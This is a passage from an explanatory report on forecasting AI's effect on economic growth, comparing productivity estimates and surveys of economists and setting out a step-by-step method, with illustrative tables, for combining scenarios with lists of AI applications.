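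Some of the smaller estimates are conditional too. Goldman Sachs expects an extra 1.5 percentage points of productivity growth a year for ten years, but only after businesses have widely adopted generative AI. Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Korinek assume that AI makes people 30 per cent more productive at cognitive work, which accounts for about 60 per cent of the economy. This raises output by 18 per cent over ten years, or about 1.8 points a year. They add another point for faster innovation, which brings their estimate to 2.8 points a year.

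Several of the 14 estimates also share a method or assumptions, so together they provide less evidence than 14 independent estimates would. Researchers at the International Monetary Fund, the European Central Bank and the Penn Wharton Budget Model all adapted Acemoglu's method. The Bank for International Settlements took its assumption about productivity partly from Goldman Sachs and from Baily and his co-authors. If Acemoglu's method leaves out an important effect, several of the low estimates are probably too low for the same reason. The estimates also differ partly because they measure different things, including GDP, output per worker and total factor productivity.

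### Do forecasters disagree about AI or about the economy?

Cunningham concluded from his collection that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics", meaning that forecasters differ mainly over how capable AI will become. Karger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion by measuring how much different sources contributed to the variance of the economists' growth forecasts for 2030. Disagreement about growth within the same scenario accounted for 16.1 per cent of the variance, and disagreement about AI progress for only 0.3 per cent. Most of the rest was the uncertainty that each economist expressed.

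The figure for AI progress is so small partly because the economists expect similar growth in each scenario. A quarter of them gave rapid progress a probability of 6.7 per cent or less, and a quarter gave it 20 per cent or more. Raising the probability from 6.7 to 20 per cent adds only about 0.13 percentage points to expected growth, whereas the middle half of their growth forecasts for the moderate scenario alone spanned 0.8 percentage points.

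Both conclusions may be right about the people they cover. Cunningham's collection includes models in which machines take over all work, while few of the economists consider anything like that likely by 2030. Karger and colleagues also acknowledge that people may interpret the same scenario differently. If one person took "rapid" to mean AI that barely meets the description and another took it to mean AI that goes far beyond it, their disagreement about AI would look like a disagreement about economics.

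The next table shows how each kind of disagreement could affect the probability of transformation. The first row uses the economists' scenario probabilities, rounded. All other inputs are invented for illustration.

| Probability of slow, moderate and rapid progress | Transformation has a 2, 15 and 60% chance in the three scenarios | Transformation has a 10, 60 and 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 39, 47 and 14% | 16% | 45% |
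| 10, 30 and 60% | 41% | 76% |

Changing either set of assumptions raises the total by about 25 points or more. Someone optimistic about both still gets only 76 per cent, so evidence about AI's progress can't produce near-certainty without equally strong evidence about its effects.

### Reasons to doubt these forecasts

Experts have tended to expect AI to advance too slowly. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, report that AI researchers moved their median date for machines that outperform people at every task from 2060 to 2047 between surveys a year apart. Their date for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. These large revisions in the same direction suggest that the earlier forecasts gave too little weight to fast progress, but they don't show that the new dates are right. Language models drafted most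 of the RAND report, although researchers checked and revised it.

The economists may also have underestimated how quickly people will use AI. Their median forecast is that people will use generative AI in 10.1 per cent of American work hours in 2030. The share was already about 6 per cent in November 2025, and if it kept growing at its recent pace, it would pass 10.1 per cent before 2030. Karger and colleagues closed their survey in February 2026, before the leading score on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 rose from almost nothing to 62.7 per cent.

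But correcting the probability of rapid progress would hardly change the economists' growth forecast. If that probability rose from 14 to 40 per cent, with 40 per cent for moderate progress and 20 per cent for slow, expected growth would rise only from about 2.5 to 2.8 per cent. For the forecast to be much higher, the economists would have to expect more growth within the rapid scenario. Karger and colleagues suggest that respondents may have relied too heavily on historical data, which the survey displayed prominently. But the economists also had reasons to expect ordinary growth, including slow adoption, an ageing population and limited supplies of energy and chips.

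There is little evidence about whose judgement to trust. The usual test is whether events that someone calls 20 per cent likely happen about 20 per cent of the time, but Sarma and colleagues point out that too few forecasts about general AI have reached their end dates for this test to be run. Superforecasters earned their reputation mainly on questions about geopolitics, often over much shorter periods. Their record is good evidence that they handle probabilities carefully, but weaker evidence that they know how fast an economy would grow with AI that nobody has yet seen.

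The respondents may also be unrepresentative. Only about 3 per cent of the 4,866 experts whom Karger and colleagues contacted completed the survey, and just two of the economists in the final sample came from the group the researchers classed as well known. The economists who responded were younger and more often European than those invited. Adjusting for experience and region made little difference to the results, but that adjustment can't correct for attitudes to AI. An engineer who expects enormous change within two years, or an economist who thinks the subject is hype, might not spend eight hours on forecasts for 2050.

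Scenarios can also leave out important cases. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) includes human extinction among its five growth scenarios. In that scenario, GDP follows the same path until 2030 as in one where general AI arrives safely, so people couldn't see the danger coming from growth statistics. Korinek and colleagues leave out catastrophic risks, financial crises and rapid progress in robotics. A central bank might still find a growth forecast useful if it ignores extinction, but a forecast of societal transformation should include that possibility.

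A set of scenarios may also fail to describe a mixed outcome. AI might match the rapid scenario in research and the slow one in robotics. Respondents who departed from Karger and colleagues' descriptions tended to imagine roughly this combination. A detailed scenario, like a detailed application, can also seem more probable than it is. Requiring the scenarios' probabilities to add up to 100 per cent limits this error but doesn't prevent it.

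### Combining scenarios with a list

A list of applications is most useful inside a scenario, where the forecaster has already settled the main common causes. The two methods fit together in this order:

1. Fix the threshold and the date. For example, total factor productivity must be at least 22 per cent higher in 2036 than it would have been without AI, which is what ten years of growth at 3 per cent instead of 1 would produce.
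2. Name the causes that many applications share, such as reliable models, capable robots and continued funding, and build scenarios from them. Keep some probability for outcomes that none of the scenarios describes.
3. Within each scenario, estimate what the applications would add, with an allowance for new products and faster research.
4. Remove the overlaps between applications.
5. Reduce the total for bottlenecks, and then for applications that people won't yet be using widely by the date.
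6. Report the chance of reaching the threshold together with the range of outcomes.

The table applies these steps to invented figures. All gains are percentages of output.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the scenario | 40% | 40% | 15% | 5% |
| Sum of the separate gains | 4% | 15% | 60% | unknown |
| After removing overlaps | 3.6% | 12% | 42% | unknown |
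| After bottlenecks | 3.6% | 10.2% | 31.5% | unknown |
| Gain by 2036, after adoption lags | 1.8% | 5.1% | 22% | unknown |
| Chance of reaching 22% | 0% | 3% | 50% | unknown |

The three described scenarios contribute 0.40 × 0 + 0.40 × 0.03 + 0.15 × 0.50, or about 9 per cent, to the chance of transformation. The unknown case could add between 0 and 5 percentage points, so the total is between about 9 and 14 per cent. The forecaster should also report a 40 per cent chance of a gain near 2 per cent, a 40 per cent chance of one near 5 per cent, and a 15 per cent chance of one near 22 per cent.

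The corrections have to differ between scenarios because overlaps and bottlenecks reduce the total more when many applications succeed, and capable AI agents might shorten adoption lags. If a forecast starts from a survey's growth estimates instead of a list of applications, correcting for bottlenecks and lags would count these effects twice, because respondents such as the economists Karger and colleagues surveyed have already allowed for them.

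Sarma and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which developments would change the forecast, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own or automating more than half of AI research. If one of these happened, the forecaster might raise the chance of rapid progress from 15 to 40 per cent and assign 35 per cent to moderate progress, 20 per cent to slow progress and 5 per cent to none of the three. The chance of transformation by 2036 would then rise to between about 21 and 26 per cent.
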